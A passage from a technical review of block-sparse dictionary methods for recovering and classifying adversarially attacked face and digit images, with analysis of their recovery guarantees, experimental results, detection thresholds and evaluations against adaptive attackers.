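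The 18.4 degrees is a best case, because real photographs are not evenly spread. Suppose half of the atoms' squared length lies along one direction, roughly the average face, and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining eight. The penalty can then reach 4.12 for the right pair, but it is only 1.41 for a wrong class along its own average face. For the guarantee to hold, the wrong class's average face would have to be about 70 degrees from the right pair's space, and the average faces of two people are much more alike than that. With atoms this concentrated, the guarantee for the class is almost as demanding as the one for the attack.

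### Wrong attacks that resemble clean images

Theorem 5.8, the block-norm version of You and Vidal's second condition, is less strict. It requires the wrong blocks to be farther than the covering radius from only the dual points. There can be infinitely many dual points under the block norm, but they form a set with zero volume.

In the evenly spread example, each dual point is a signal vector of length 3 plus or minus the unit vector along the attack line. Let u be the atom of a wrong one-dimensional attack block. The condition for this block then becomes

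**3 × (length of u's projection onto the signal subspace) + |cosine between u and the right attack| < 1**

The factor of 3 makes resemblance to the clean signal three times as harmful as resemblance to the right attack. If u is perpendicular to the right attack, it must still be more than 70.5 degrees from the signal subspace, whereas any nonzero angle to the right attack is enough when u is perpendicular to the signal subspace. The worst confusion therefore comes from an attack atom that looks like part of a clean image, because the attack block can then produce that part of the image for a third of the penalty the signal block would incur.

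The l2 and l-infinity attacks are 37 degrees apart, so the formula requires the wrong attack to be more than 86 degrees from the signal subspace. A random direction in 784 dimensions is typically about 84 degrees from a nine-dimensional subspace, which is slightly too close. An l1 attack that changes ten pixels is about 71 degrees from the l2 attack, which lowers the requirement to 77 degrees, and a random direction would meet that. The relaxed theorem therefore makes it plausible that the solver can recognise l1 attacks, but leaves the other two types in doubt. However, real attacks may resemble clean images more than random directions do.

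Here too, the condition is easier to meet for wrong classes than for wrong attacks. A nine-dimensional class that is 37 degrees from the signal subspace meets it if the class is more than 53 degrees from the right attack, whereas the wrong attack at 37 degrees needed 86 degrees.

### Gaps in the guarantee

As printed, the set of wrong blocks in the proposition and theorems is incomplete. It includes every signal block of another class and every attack block of another type, but leaves out attack blocks of the right type for the wrong class. For an l2 attack on a 3, for example, it omits the nine blocks for l2 attacks on other digits, out of 29 wrong attack blocks. For the faces, it omits 37 of 113. The solver can use the omitted blocks, so the printed inequality doesn't protect against them. One of them might resemble a clean 3 and replace part of the signal while adding little to the solver's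 objective.

We can fix this by counting every block except the right two as wrong. The swap argument then works as before, but the condition is harder to meet because the previously omitted blocks are likely to be close to the right one. In the earlier two-class ReLU example, the attack blocks of both classes fit equally well, so no method can tell which one is right. That wouldn't matter much if the signal block still gave the class and the attack block were needed only for the attack type.

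It matters more for Thaker and colleagues' remark that, because attacks depend on the class, the program still recovers the class when the signal subspace and its attack subspace overlap. This means reading the class from the attack block, which requires telling apart attacks of the same type on different classes, and the printed condition doesn't cover that comparison.

The theorems also assume that the two dictionaries reproduce the input exactly, but in practice Thaker and colleagues solve a relaxed problem that allows some error. The available results for noisy data concern one dictionary, the plain l1 norm and Gaussian noise. Elhamifar and colleagues show that noise of length ε tightens the noise-free condition to ν + ε < r. Their bound on the reconstruction error is loose. For 200 atoms per class and 784 pixels, it is at least 43 times the noise, even with perfectly spread atoms and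 well-separated classes, so noise above 2.3% of the signal's length would make the permitted error larger than the signal.

Small departures from a subspace can also increase the covering radius. Sixty-four photographs of one face lie near a nine-dimensional subspace but span more than nine dimensions. The atoms have almost no length in the extra directions, so producing a vector there requires very large coefficients, and the covering radius is close to 90 degrees. One could first project the atoms onto the nine-dimensional subspace, but the remainder would then be noise, which the theorems don't allow.

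For the digits, counting dimensions rules out a guarantee that covers every input. If the 200 atoms of each block are linearly independent, a signal block and its attack block can together span up to 400 dimensions. Take a 3 with an l2 attack and an 8 with an l1 attack. If each pair spans 400 dimensions, the two spaces must share at least 16, because an image has only 784. An input in the shared part can be explained by either pair, and Proposition 5.1 would require each explanation to have a lower objective value than the other, which is impossible. Few of the inputs that either pair can produce lie exactly in the overlap, so the method may still work on typical digits, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

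Near overlaps are also common. When every block has 200 dimensions, the evenly spread calculation requires all wrong blocks to be more than 45 degrees from the right pair's space, but random subspaces of these sizes typically come within about 14 degrees of it.

Both theorems give only sufficient conditions, so the method may still work when those conditions aren't met. Thaker and colleagues don't measure the covering radius or the angular distance for the faces or the digits, so their accuracy figures are evidence of how well the method works but don't show that its guarantees apply.

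Anyone with the dictionaries could bracket the answer with ordinary singular value decompositions. Let Q be a matrix of perpendicular unit vectors that span the right pair's space, and calculate

**ρ = (smallest singular value of Qᵀ[right blocks]) / (largest singular value of QᵀD[b] over all wrong blocks b)**

The condition of Theorem 5.5 holds for that pair if ρ is above √2 and fails if ρ is 1 or less. Values in between need a finer calculation. This test follows from the definitions but is not in the paper. It should use the complete set of wrong blocks and has to be repeated for all 30 digit-attack pairs or all 114 face-attack pairs.

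### What survives when exact recovery fails

Even when the signal and attack can't be recovered exactly, the input can still determine part of the signal. Suppose the class and attack type are known, but the signal and attack subspaces intersect in a line. Any two ways of splitting the input into signal and attack then differ only by a vector on that line, which can be assigned to either part. If the signal subspace has nine dimensions and one coordinate is taken along that line, the input still determines the other eight.

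*Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues, 2026) develops a full theory of partial recovery for a different kind of attack. A known matrix A maps an unknown vector x to a set of measurements, and the attacker then changes up to q of them by any amount. For images, the measurements would be pixels, A would be a dictionary, and x would be the clean image's coefficients.

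Two candidates for x are indistinguishable if each matches the measurements after at most q changes, so their predictions can differ in at most 2q places. For every choice of 2q rows to delete from A, the remaining rows span a subspace. The paper calls the intersection of all these subspaces the robust subspace. The projection of x onto it can be determined whatever the attacker does, but nothing more about x is guaranteed.

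Their first example has five measurements, equal to s, t, s + t, s and t, where s is the average of three unknowns and t is the average of two others. The five unknowns can't be recovered even without an attack, but s and t are still certain if the attacker changes one measurement. For instance, s can be obtained in three ways: from the first measurement, from the fourth, or by subtracting t from the third.

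One can extract the certain part by taking any x that disagrees with the fewest measurements and projecting it onto the robust subspace. Halder and colleagues prove that this always works, but that computing the robust subspace is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices, though some special cases are easy. If A has m rows and n columns of independent Gaussian entries, all of x is recoverable when q is at most (m − n)/2, and nothing is guaranteed above that. For one class with 784 pixels and 200 Gaussian atoms, the limit is 292 changed pixels. With all ten classes in one dictionary, there are 2,000 coefficients and only 784 pixels, so changing even one pixel leaves nothing certain unless one also assumes that the coefficients are sparse.

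The theory suits attacks on a few pixels, and could apply to an l1 attack that changes only ten. It doesn't help against l2 and l-infinity attacks that change nearly every pixel, because it ignores how small the changes are. It also describes coefficients rather than labels. Very different coefficients can belong to the same class, so a classifier may label an image correctly even when the robust subspace contains only the origin.

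## Solving for signal and attack together, with results on faces and digits

In practice, Thaker and colleagues allow some reconstruction error and look for the coefficients that minimise

**½‖x′ − Dₛcₛ − Dₐcₐ‖₂² + λₛ × (block norm of cₛ) + λₐ × (block norm of cₐ)**

The penalties λₛ and λₐ determine how much the signal and attack coefficients count compared with the error.

### What the penalties do

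If the penalties λₛ and λₐ are too high, the best solution sets every coefficient to zero and treats the whole input as error. Thaker and colleagues show that this happens once λₛ is at least the highest score of any signal block and λₐ is at least the highest score of any attack block. A block's score, ‖D[b]ᵀx′‖₂, is the length of the vector of inner products between its atoms and the input, and it measures how strongly the block correlates with the input.

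If the penalties are too low, the solution uses too many blocks. As both penalties approach zero, the reconstruction becomes exact, which works for data that fit the model perfectly. With a real image, an exact reconstruction needs extra blocks to represent whatever the blocks for the correct class and attack can't.

If λₐ is much smaller than λₛ, the solver can lower the objective by using attack atoms to represent parts of the clean image. The recovery theorems weight the two block norms equally, so they don't directly cover unequal penalties.

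### The active-set algorithm

Only a few blocks should end up with nonzero coefficients, so it would be wasteful to solve for all of them. Thaker and colleagues keep a list of active signal blocks and a list of active attack blocks, and ignore the rest until there is a reason to add them. The reason comes from the optimality conditions. At the best solution, every block with nonzero coefficients has a correlation with the remaining error exactly equal to its penalty, and no other block has a higher one. An inactive block whose correlation exceeds the penalty therefore belongs on the list. The algorithm works as follows:

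1. Set all coefficients to zero and start with empty lists. The remaining error is the whole input.
2. Compute every block's correlation with the remaining error.
3. Set λₛ to γ times the highest signal score and λₐ to γ times the highest attack score, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ close to 1, the first penalties are just below the values that give all zeros.
4. Add the highest-scoring signal block and the highest-scoring attack type to the lists.
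5. Solve the problem using only the listed blocks, and compute the new error.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when a list gains no new block.

Homotopy methods follow the solution as the penalty decreases. For the plain l1 norm, the solution moves in straight lines between breakpoints, so an algorithm can jump from one breakpoint to the next. For the block norm, the path is curved, and Thaker and colleagues approximate it with a sequence of decreasing penalties.

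A small example shows why the penalties have to come down gradually. Let class A have the atom (1, 0, 0) and class B the atom (0, 0, 1). Attack P has the atom (0, 1, 0), and attack Q has (0.28, 0, 0.96), which slightly resembles an image of A. The input is (10, 1, 0), a clean image of A with strength 10 plus attack P with strength 1. With γ = 0.5, class A enters in the first round, and the rest goes like this:

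| Round | Error at the start | Scores of P and Q | λₛ and λₐ | New coefficients of A, P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1, 0) | 1 and 2.8 | 5 and 1.4 | 5, 0 and 0 |
| 2 | (5, 1, 0) | 1 and 1.4 | 2.5 and 0.7 | 7.5, 0 and 0 |
| 3 | (2.5, 1, 0) | 1 and 0.7 | 1.25 and 0.5 | 8.75, 0.5 and 0 |

Q, the wrong attack, enters first because it resembles the clean image, which still makes up most of the error. Q does no harm here because its coefficient stays at zero. Attack P gets the higher score only after A accounts for most of the image. But neither list grows in round two, so the stopping rule, taken literally, would end the search before P enters. The program behind the published results may have used a different rule.

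The penalties also shrink the coefficients. After three rounds, A's coefficient is 8.75 instead of 10, and P's is 0.5 instead of 1. In this example, refitting the chosen blocks by least squares would remove the shrinkage.

### What the size of the dictionary costs

In the digit problem, one signal block and one attack block together have 400 coefficients, compared with 8,000 for the full dictionary. The printed algorithm adds an attack type without specifying a class. If that activates the type's blocks for all ten digits, the first round has 2,200 coefficients. In each round, the algorithm still compares the error with all 8,000 atoms, which takes about 6.3 million multiplications. This is little work for a computer, and it grows in proportion to the number of atoms.

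The attack dictionary has to be built only once. With the attack settings from the digit tests, this takes 400 gradient steps per training image across the three norms, or 800,000 steps for 2,000 images. The network doesn't need retraining. Thaker and colleagues say the active lists reduce the running time significantly, but they give no timings or value for γ. They limited the solver for each subproblem to 50 iterations, so its solutions may be approximate.

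### Reading the class, the attack type and the clean image

Thaker and colleagues extend the residual rule to two dictionaries. To find the class, they subtract the entire estimated attack from the input, then subtract the contribution of one class at a time:

**error of class i = ‖x′ − Dₛ[i]cₛ[i] − Dₐcₐ‖₂**

SBSC picks the class with the smallest error. To find the attack type, they subtract the entire estimated signal, then one attack type at a time, using only the attack blocks of the predicted class i:

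**error of attack type j = ‖x′ − Dₛcₛ − Dₐ[i][j]cₐ[i][j]‖₂**

SBSAD picks the attack type with the smallest error. It compares only the attack blocks of the predicted class, so a wrong class prediction can also lead to a wrong attack type.

In the example, the errors after round three are 1.35 for class A and 10.01 for class B, but 1.35 for attack P and 1.60 for attack Q. The margin between the attacks is much smaller than the margin between the classes because the attack is much smaller than the image. The leftover 1.25 of the clean image is larger than the whole attack.

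The cleaned image is Dₛ[i]cₛ[i], the predicted class's part of the reconstruction. Passing it to the original network gives a second prediction, which Thaker and colleagues call SBSC+CNN. They also test a block-sparse classifier (BSC), which has no attack dictionary and so must represent the whole input with training images.

### Results on faces

Thaker and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to recognise the 38 people in Extended Yale B. It was 96.3% accurate on clean photographs. They then attacked it with PGD under each norm. They describe taking 200 training examples per block, but the dataset has only 64 frontal photographs of each person, so the face blocks must have been smaller.

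| Attack | Network | BSC | BSC + network | SBSC | SBSC + network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, cap 0.02 | 15.1% | 79% | 2% | 97% | 93% |
| l2, cap 0.75 | 4.2% | 51% | 2% | 96% | 87% |
| l1, cap 15 | 53.7% | 81% | 3% | 96% | 93% |
| Average | 24.3% | 70.3% | 2.3% | 96.3% | 91% |

The attack dictionary raised average accuracy by 26 points over BSC. Both classifiers received the same images, so this is good evidence that modelling the attack helps when new attacks are of the same kind as those in the dictionary.

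The cleaned images improved even more. BSC identified the right person 70% of the time, but the network was only 2.3% accurate on BSC's reconstructions, about what guessing among 38 people would give. Thaker and colleagues take this to mean that a lot of noise remained. Without an attack dictionary, the perturbation can end up in the coefficients of the right person, where it doesn't change BSC's classification but still causes the network to misclassify the image.

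The size of the l-infinity attack is uncertain because the results give a cap of 0.02, but the paper's appendix gives 0.1. The experiment also doesn't include a network trained to resist attacks, so it doesn't show whether SBSC beats other defences on faces.

### Results on digits

The MNIST network was convolutional, so it applied the same small filters across the whole image. Two of the comparison methods in the table below use adversarial training. One network was trained on l-infinity attacks only, and the other on attacks generated by multi steepest descent (MSD), which Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. At each step, MSD computes an update under each of the three norms and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

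| Attack | Undefended network | l-infinity training | MSD training | BSC | SBSC | SBSC + network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| l-infinity, cap 0.3 | 0.03% | 90.3% | 62.7% | 54% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| l2, cap 2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 70.2% | 76% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| l1, cap 10 | 42.0% | 61.8% | 70.4% | 75% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Average under attack | 28.7% | 73.6% | 67.8% | 68.3% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

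SBSC had the highest average under attack, though l-infinity training was 13 points better against the attack it was made for. SBSC was also less accurate on clean digits than any of the networks. (A 2023 paper by the same researchers puts its clean accuracy at 92%, not 94%.)

Under attack, SBSC and the network that classified its cleaned images had almost identical accuracy. Thaker and colleagues conclude that the cleaned image is a good model of the original. It is at least a recognisable digit, but the network would label any typical 3 as "3", whether or not it resembled the original. Measuring the distance between the cleaned image and the original would test this conclusion directly.

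The results on clean digits are puzzling. SBSC labelled 94% of the digits correctly, but the network labelled 99% of the reconstructions correctly, even though each reconstruction uses only images of the digit that SBSC predicted. For at least 5% of the test images, the network must therefore have given the right label to a combination of images of a wrong digit. This is possible because 200 images of one digit can combine into many other shapes, but the network made no such corrections on average under attack.

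### Naming the attack type

SBSAD's accuracy varied widely between norms:

| Attack | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 52% | 73.2% |
| l2 | 76% | 46% |
| l1 | 39% | 36.6% |
| Average | 55.7% | 51.9% |

Any method that ignores the image averages 33.3% over the three norms, even if it favours one answer, so SBSAD does extract some information. It identified l1 attacks poorly on both datasets, although one-step attacks suggest they should be easy to identify, since an l1 attack on a single pixel is nearly perpendicular to the other two types. The follow-up paper, *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023), reports that l1 and l2 attacks are the pair that is hard to tell apart.

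A likely reason is that an l1 attack with many steps no longer looks like the one-step formula. In the version Maini and colleagues used, each step changes 5 to 20 pixels, so over 100 steps the changes can spread across much of the digit.

Attack size may explain why l-infinity attacks were the easiest to identify on digits. At a cap of 0.3, the Euclidean length of such an attack can reach 8.4, compared with 2 for the l2 attack and about 3.2 for the l1 attack. A longer attack stands out more from the leftover of the clean image. A test in which Thaker and colleagues varied the strength of the test attacks but kept the dictionaries fixed supports this explanation. Stronger attacks were easier to identify but made the digit harder to classify.

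SBSC often gets the digit right even when SBSAD gets the attack wrong. On average, SBSC classified 83% of the digits correctly, but SBSAD identified only 52% of the attack types. Apparently, even a wrong attack block can remove enough of the perturbation for SBSC to classify the digit.

### Attacks that are not in the dictionary

Thaker and colleagues also tried three attacks that they hadn't used as atoms. The momentum iterative method (MIM) is similar to PGD, but each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. Carlini-Wagner (C-W) and decoupled direction and norm (DDN) search for the smallest l2 perturbation that changes the network's output class. All three cut the undefended network's accuracy on digits to almost zero.

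| Attack | l-infinity training | MSD training | BSC | SBSC | Attack type named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM, l-infinity | 92.3% | 71.0% | 59.5% | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| C-W, l2 | 79.6% | 74.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| DDN, l2 | 63.9% | 69.5% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 57.8% |
| Average | 78.6% | 71.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 65.7% |

The attack dictionary helped against MIM, whose perturbations should resemble the PGD atoms. Against the two l2 attacks, BSC did about two points better without the dictionary. These attacks stop at the smallest change that fools the network, so they probably leave the digit nearly intact for a different classifier. BSC's 89% accuracy against them is close to its 92% on clean digits. With so little perturbation to remove, the attack atoms may mostly have removed parts of the digit.

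The 65.7% average for naming these attacks isn't comparable to the 51.9% for PGD, because two of the three unseen attacks use the l2 norm and always answering "l2" would score 66.7%. The individual figures are more informative, and SBSAD named each norm correctly more often here than with PGD.

Some of the PGD attacks were weak. Under the same l2 cap of 2, C-W and DDN reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%, while PGD left it at 44.1%. Many of the images in the l2 test therefore came from attacks that had failed.

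### An uneven comparison with trained networks

SBSC's lead over the adversarially trained networks is less impressive than it looks because the attacks were different. The accuracies of those networks under attack match, to the decimal, the figures published by Maini and colleagues, who attacked each trained network using its own gradients. SBSC was tested on attacks computed on the undefended network, which were not designed to fool its solver.

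BSC has no defence, yet its 68.3% average on PGD attacks is slightly above the 67.8% of MSD training. Its main advantage is that the attacks target a different classifier. Testing another undefended classifier, such as nearest neighbour, on the same images would be a useful control. The 14.5-point gain from BSC to SBSC on digits is more trustworthy because neither was the target. An adaptive attack on the solver could change both results.

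The tests also differed in thoroughness. Maini and colleagues restarted their attacks ten times from random points and found that restarts typically lowered accuracy by 5 to 10%. Thaker and colleagues used the same number and size of steps but don't mention restarts.

Averaging over the norms also overstates robustness, because an attacker can choose whichever norm works. Maini and colleagues therefore counted an image as correct only if the network withstood every attack on it. They included attacks that need no gradients, such as the pointwise attack, which changes individual pixels. By this measure, the network trained on l-infinity attacks, which had the best average of the trained networks in Thaker and colleagues' comparison, had an accuracy of only 3.7%, compared with 58.4% for the network trained with MSD.

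The corresponding figure for SBSC isn't known. Its error rates under the three PGD attacks are 22.7%, 14.7% and 14.0%. If the errors all fall on different images, SBSC classifies 48.6% of the digits correctly under all three attacks. If they overlap as much as possible, it classifies 77.3% correctly. Both percentages would apply only to PGD attacks on the original network.

Both datasets are small and simple, and faces under changing light are close to ideal for the model. In their 2023 paper, the same researchers report that SBSC averaged only 24% accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images, and 17% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, replacing the signal dictionary with an image generator raised their accuracy at identifying the attack type to 83.7%, so much of SBSAD's difficulty on digits seems to come from the signal model.

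The 2023 paper also says that the theory behind the attack dictionary holds only for fully connected, locally linear networks, which include the face network but not the digit network. That restriction seems stricter than necessary, because convolutions and max pooling (keeping the largest value in each small patch) are also linear within a region. The lack of training images in the same region is a more serious gap.

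### Later work

Independent replications of the 2022 results are hard to find, and research from 2025 and 2026 is mostly on related questions. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) cite the 2022 method among approaches that are tailored to particular families of attack and rely on strong assumptions about how the attacker optimises.

They describe an attacker by three things: what it knows about the model, which changes it can make, and what it wants to achieve. For linear models, they prove that observing one attack isn't enough to determine all three, because given any two, one can choose the third so that the observed attack is the best possible one. SBSAD reduces this ambiguity by assuming a known network and only three possible norms, but doesn't remove it. For example, if every entry of the gradient is 1, the one-step l2 and l-infinity attacks point in the same direction, so no method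 can tell them apart by direction.

In experiments on artificial data, Choi and colleagues found attackers that reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly, but they often couldn't identify the real attacker's limits. Even with partial information about those limits, their score for recovering them for an attacker on a linear model fell from 1.00 with two input variables to 0.07 with sixteen, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the initial guess. With quadratic models and many observed attacks, the score stayed near 1. Defences based on the inferred attackers still achieved roughly 90 to 100% of the improvement that knowing the real attacker would have given. However, their method needs the clean version of each attacked input, which SBSC has to estimate.

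Other recent papers use related ideas for different purposes. *ReLATE+* chooses a classifier for a time series based on the predicted group of attacks on it. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports evidence that networks resist attacks better when their input features come from sparse principal component analysis, in which each feature depends on few pixels. These features are fixed, whereas SBSC looks for a new sparse combination of blocks for every input.

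*A Geometric View of SRC* (2026) re-examines the residual rule using learned features. It separates the geometry of the classes, which limits how well the rule can work, from the accuracy of the solver that computes the residuals. The 2022 experiments don't separate these two causes of error. SBSC's mistakes on digits could come from overlapping blocks or from stopping the solver after 50 iterations. Running the solver to convergence on the same images would help distinguish between these explanations.

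## Deciding whether an input was attacked, and testing against an informed attacker

SBSAD assigns one of three attack types to every input, including clean ones, and Thaker and colleagues report no result for it on clean digits. Deciding whether an input was attacked requires a score that separates attacked inputs from clean ones and a threshold for raising an alarm.

### Three possible scores

The first candidate is the attack energy, the length of Dₐcₐ divided by the length of the input. Ideally it is zero for a clean image, but attack atoms can also represent natural details that the training images don't capture. In the earlier example, the input (10, 1, 0) was an image of class A plus attack P, and the solver gave P a coefficient of 0.5. A clean image of A with a blemish identical to the attack would get the same coefficient, because the input would be the same. An MNIST digit typically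 has a length of about 9, so a reconstruction error of one fifth of that length, about 1.8, is almost as large as an l2 attack at its cap of 2. The active-set algorithm makes this worse by lowering λₐ as the remaining error shrinks, which admits attack blocks even when little error remains. A fixed λₐ would suit detection better.

The second score is the total residual, the part of the input that neither dictionary can rebuild. It should be large for an unfamiliar attack or a picture of something else. But it is small for attacks that the attack dictionary represents well, so this score would miss them. It may be better to fit the input with and without the attack dictionary and measure how much the residual falls. The residual will fall somewhat even without an attack, since a block of 200 atoms can represent part of any random leftover.

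The third is the sparsity concentration index, which Wright and colleagues proposed in 2009 for rejecting photographs of people outside the training set:

**index = (k × largest class share − 1) / (k − 1)**

Here k is the number of classes, and a class's share is the l1 norm of its coefficients divided by the l1 norm of all the coefficients. The index is 1 if one class has all the coefficients and 0 if every class has an equal share. With ten digits, the index is 0.78 if the largest share is 80% and 0.44 if it is 50%. A low value would suggest an attack, but an attack that closely imitates one wrong class also produces a high value. The index should come from a fit without the attack dictionary, because a dictionary that absorbs the perturbation leaves the signal coefficients as concentrated as those of a clean image.

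### Setting the threshold on clean data

Setting each threshold requires only a large set of clean images. The threshold is the score that 5% of them exceed (or, for the concentration index, fall below), which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. These images must not be in the dictionary, because any image in it can be reconstructed perfectly from its own atom.

Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. With 1,000 held-out images, 50 are beyond a 5% threshold, but only one is beyond a 0.1% threshold, so a single odd image can shift the 0.1% threshold. Extended Yale B has 2,414 photographs, and the dictionary needs many of them. If some classes fit their subspaces worse than others and all classes share a threshold, most false alarms will also come from those classes. A separate threshold for each class would correct this but need even more images.

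Measuring the detection rate requires attacked inputs, and the result applies only to attacks like those tested. The 2026 study of network intrusion detection includes this warning about its own figures.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacked and the detector catches 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. So about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct.

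The table shows the share of alarms that are correct at other false-alarm rates, with the detection rate still at 95%. In the last column, half the test inputs are attacked, which makes the same detector look far more useful.

| False-alarm rate | 1 in 1,000 attacked | Half attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99.99% |

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of escaping detection, there is a better-than-even chance that at least one of 14 attempts escapes.

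### Measuring distance from the clean data

Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019), in *Invert and Defend*, tested a nonlinear version of the residual score. They searched a trained image generator's possible outputs for the one closest to the input, then measured the distance between the two in the features of the classifier's second-to-last layer. They preferred features to pixels because pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images are.

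They reported the AUC, the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Of their four attacks, FGSM and C-W targeted only the classifier, while reparameterization and BPDA also took the projection onto the generator into account.

| Dataset | FGSM | C-W | Reparameterization | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
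| Fashion-MNIST | 0.993 | 0.854 | 0.985 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.813 | 0.837 | 0.547 | 0.781 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.904 | 0.776 | 0.478 | 0.723 |

The score works well on digits and much less well on photographs. Under one attack on CelebA, clean faces scored higher than attacked ones slightly more than half the time. Even the attacks that took the projection into account aimed to change the label rather than lower the detection score, so the detector would probably perform worse than the table shows against an attacker who wants to avoid detection. An AUC of 0.99 also doesn't determine how many attacks the detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

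Lin and colleagues observe that detection and cleaning complement each other, because detection works well on large perturbations, which are hard to remove, and cleaning works well on small ones, which are hard to detect. The same could be true of SBSC, whose dictionaries also separate an input into an image and a remainder.

### What attackers who knew the detector achieved

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examines ten detectors from seven papers. Three of the detectors use principal component analysis, so they are related to the subspace model. The paper considers three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows how it works but not its exact parameters, and one who knows everything about it.

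Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise attacked digits. They caught 98.5% and 98% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about them, but every attack succeeded when the attacker did. The average l2 length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 and 2.31 with one. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of even the uninformed attacks meant a 40% false-alarm rate. At those rates, if 1 input in 1,000 were attacked, only about 1 alarm in 570 would be correct.

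The informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner therefore caution against relying on MNIST alone.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all had already undergone some adaptive testing. The table gives four results on CIFAR-10, with perturbations capped at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. Accuracy for the second defence assumes a 5% false-alarm rate.

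| Defence | Earlier result | After a better adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether class scores are stable under random noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% accuracy | 37% accuracy |
| Deleting random pixels and rebuilding the image with a low-rank approximation | 35% accuracy | 15% accuracy |
| Keeping only the largest activations in each layer, plus adversarial training | 50% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |

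The first detector relied on the tendency of common attacks to produce images that are either unusually close to the boundary between classes or classified with unusual confidence. Its test picks up both, but an attack doesn't need to have either property, so the detector could miss some attacks. Checking for a large attack energy could also miss some, because it identifies attacks that resemble those in the dictionary.

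The low-rank and sparse structure used in the third and fourth defences gave little protection. An adversarially trained version of the low-rank defence ended at 32%, below the 40% or more that the same network reached with adversarial training alone.

### What an adaptive evaluation requires

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker should build an adaptive attack after the defence is fully specified, subject only to the threat model's limits, such as the cap on the perturbation. If the defender changes the defence, the evaluation has to start again. They compare the final adaptive attack to evaluating a trained model on test data.

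They also recommend running many attacks and counting the best one for each image, as Maini and colleagues did.

Tramèr and colleagues add several requirements:

- The test should cover the whole defence, including any step that cleans the input.
- The attacker's objective should measure success directly, so that a higher value always means a stronger attack. Objectives with many separate terms often fail this test.
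- The attack has to suit the particular defence. One can always construct a weak defence that stops a given attack, so surviving attacks on earlier defences proves little.
- Automated tools can't replace this work. The best-known one, AutoAttack, fell short on two of the four defences it shared with their study, and such tools can't be applied directly to many detectors.

Evaluators can check whether an attack works by running it with a very large cap. With an l-infinity cap of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. One of the thirteen defences still had nearly 40% accuracy at this cap, which showed that the original attack wasn't working. A better attack brought accuracy below 5% at a cap of only 0.031, where the original evaluation had found 57%.

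Thaker and colleagues don't report testing SBSC or SBSAD against an adaptive attack. They designed their attacks against the neural network, so these were only transfer attacks on the solver. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of roughly 50% accuracy or less. Both block-sparse classifiers kept more than 50% accuracy under every PGD attack, but a classifier with little robustness could have done the same.

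An adaptive evaluation of SBSC would assume that the attacker knows both dictionaries, the penalties and any detection threshold. It would test the solver, the residual rule and the threshold together, and also report accuracy and false alarms on clean images. Solving an optimisation problem for every input makes gradients harder to compute, but this is not evidence that SBSC is robust.

### The sparse Fourier defence

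*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) proposed a method closely related to SBSC for attacks that change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Like SBSC, it splits the input into a signal and an attack, each sparse in its own dictionary. The signal dictionary consists of wave patterns like those in JPEG compression, and the attack dictionary has one atom per pixel.

The algorithm starts with its estimates of the signal and the attack at zero and alternates between two steps. In one, it subtracts the current estimate of the attack from the input and keeps the k largest wave coefficients of what is left. In the other, it subtracts the current estimate of the signal from the input and keeps the t largest pixel errors. The neural network then classifies the recovered signal.

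In one experiment, changing 30 pixels reduced a network's accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the algorithm restored it to 83.1%. The researchers also proved a recovery theorem that doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. They acknowledged that none of the tested attacks was designed to defeat their algorithm. They thought such an attack would be difficult because the algorithm wasn't differentiable, and suggested starting the algorithm from random values as an extra precaution.

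Tramèr and colleagues found that the algorithm was differentiable after all. When they attacked it together with the network, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. They had already doubted the original claim of over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, because earlier research had found that changing 25 was enough to alter how people read a digit.

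The successful attack does not contradict the theorem, which limits the distance between the recovered signal and the clean one. As Bafna and colleagues recognised, a network's output can change within that distance.

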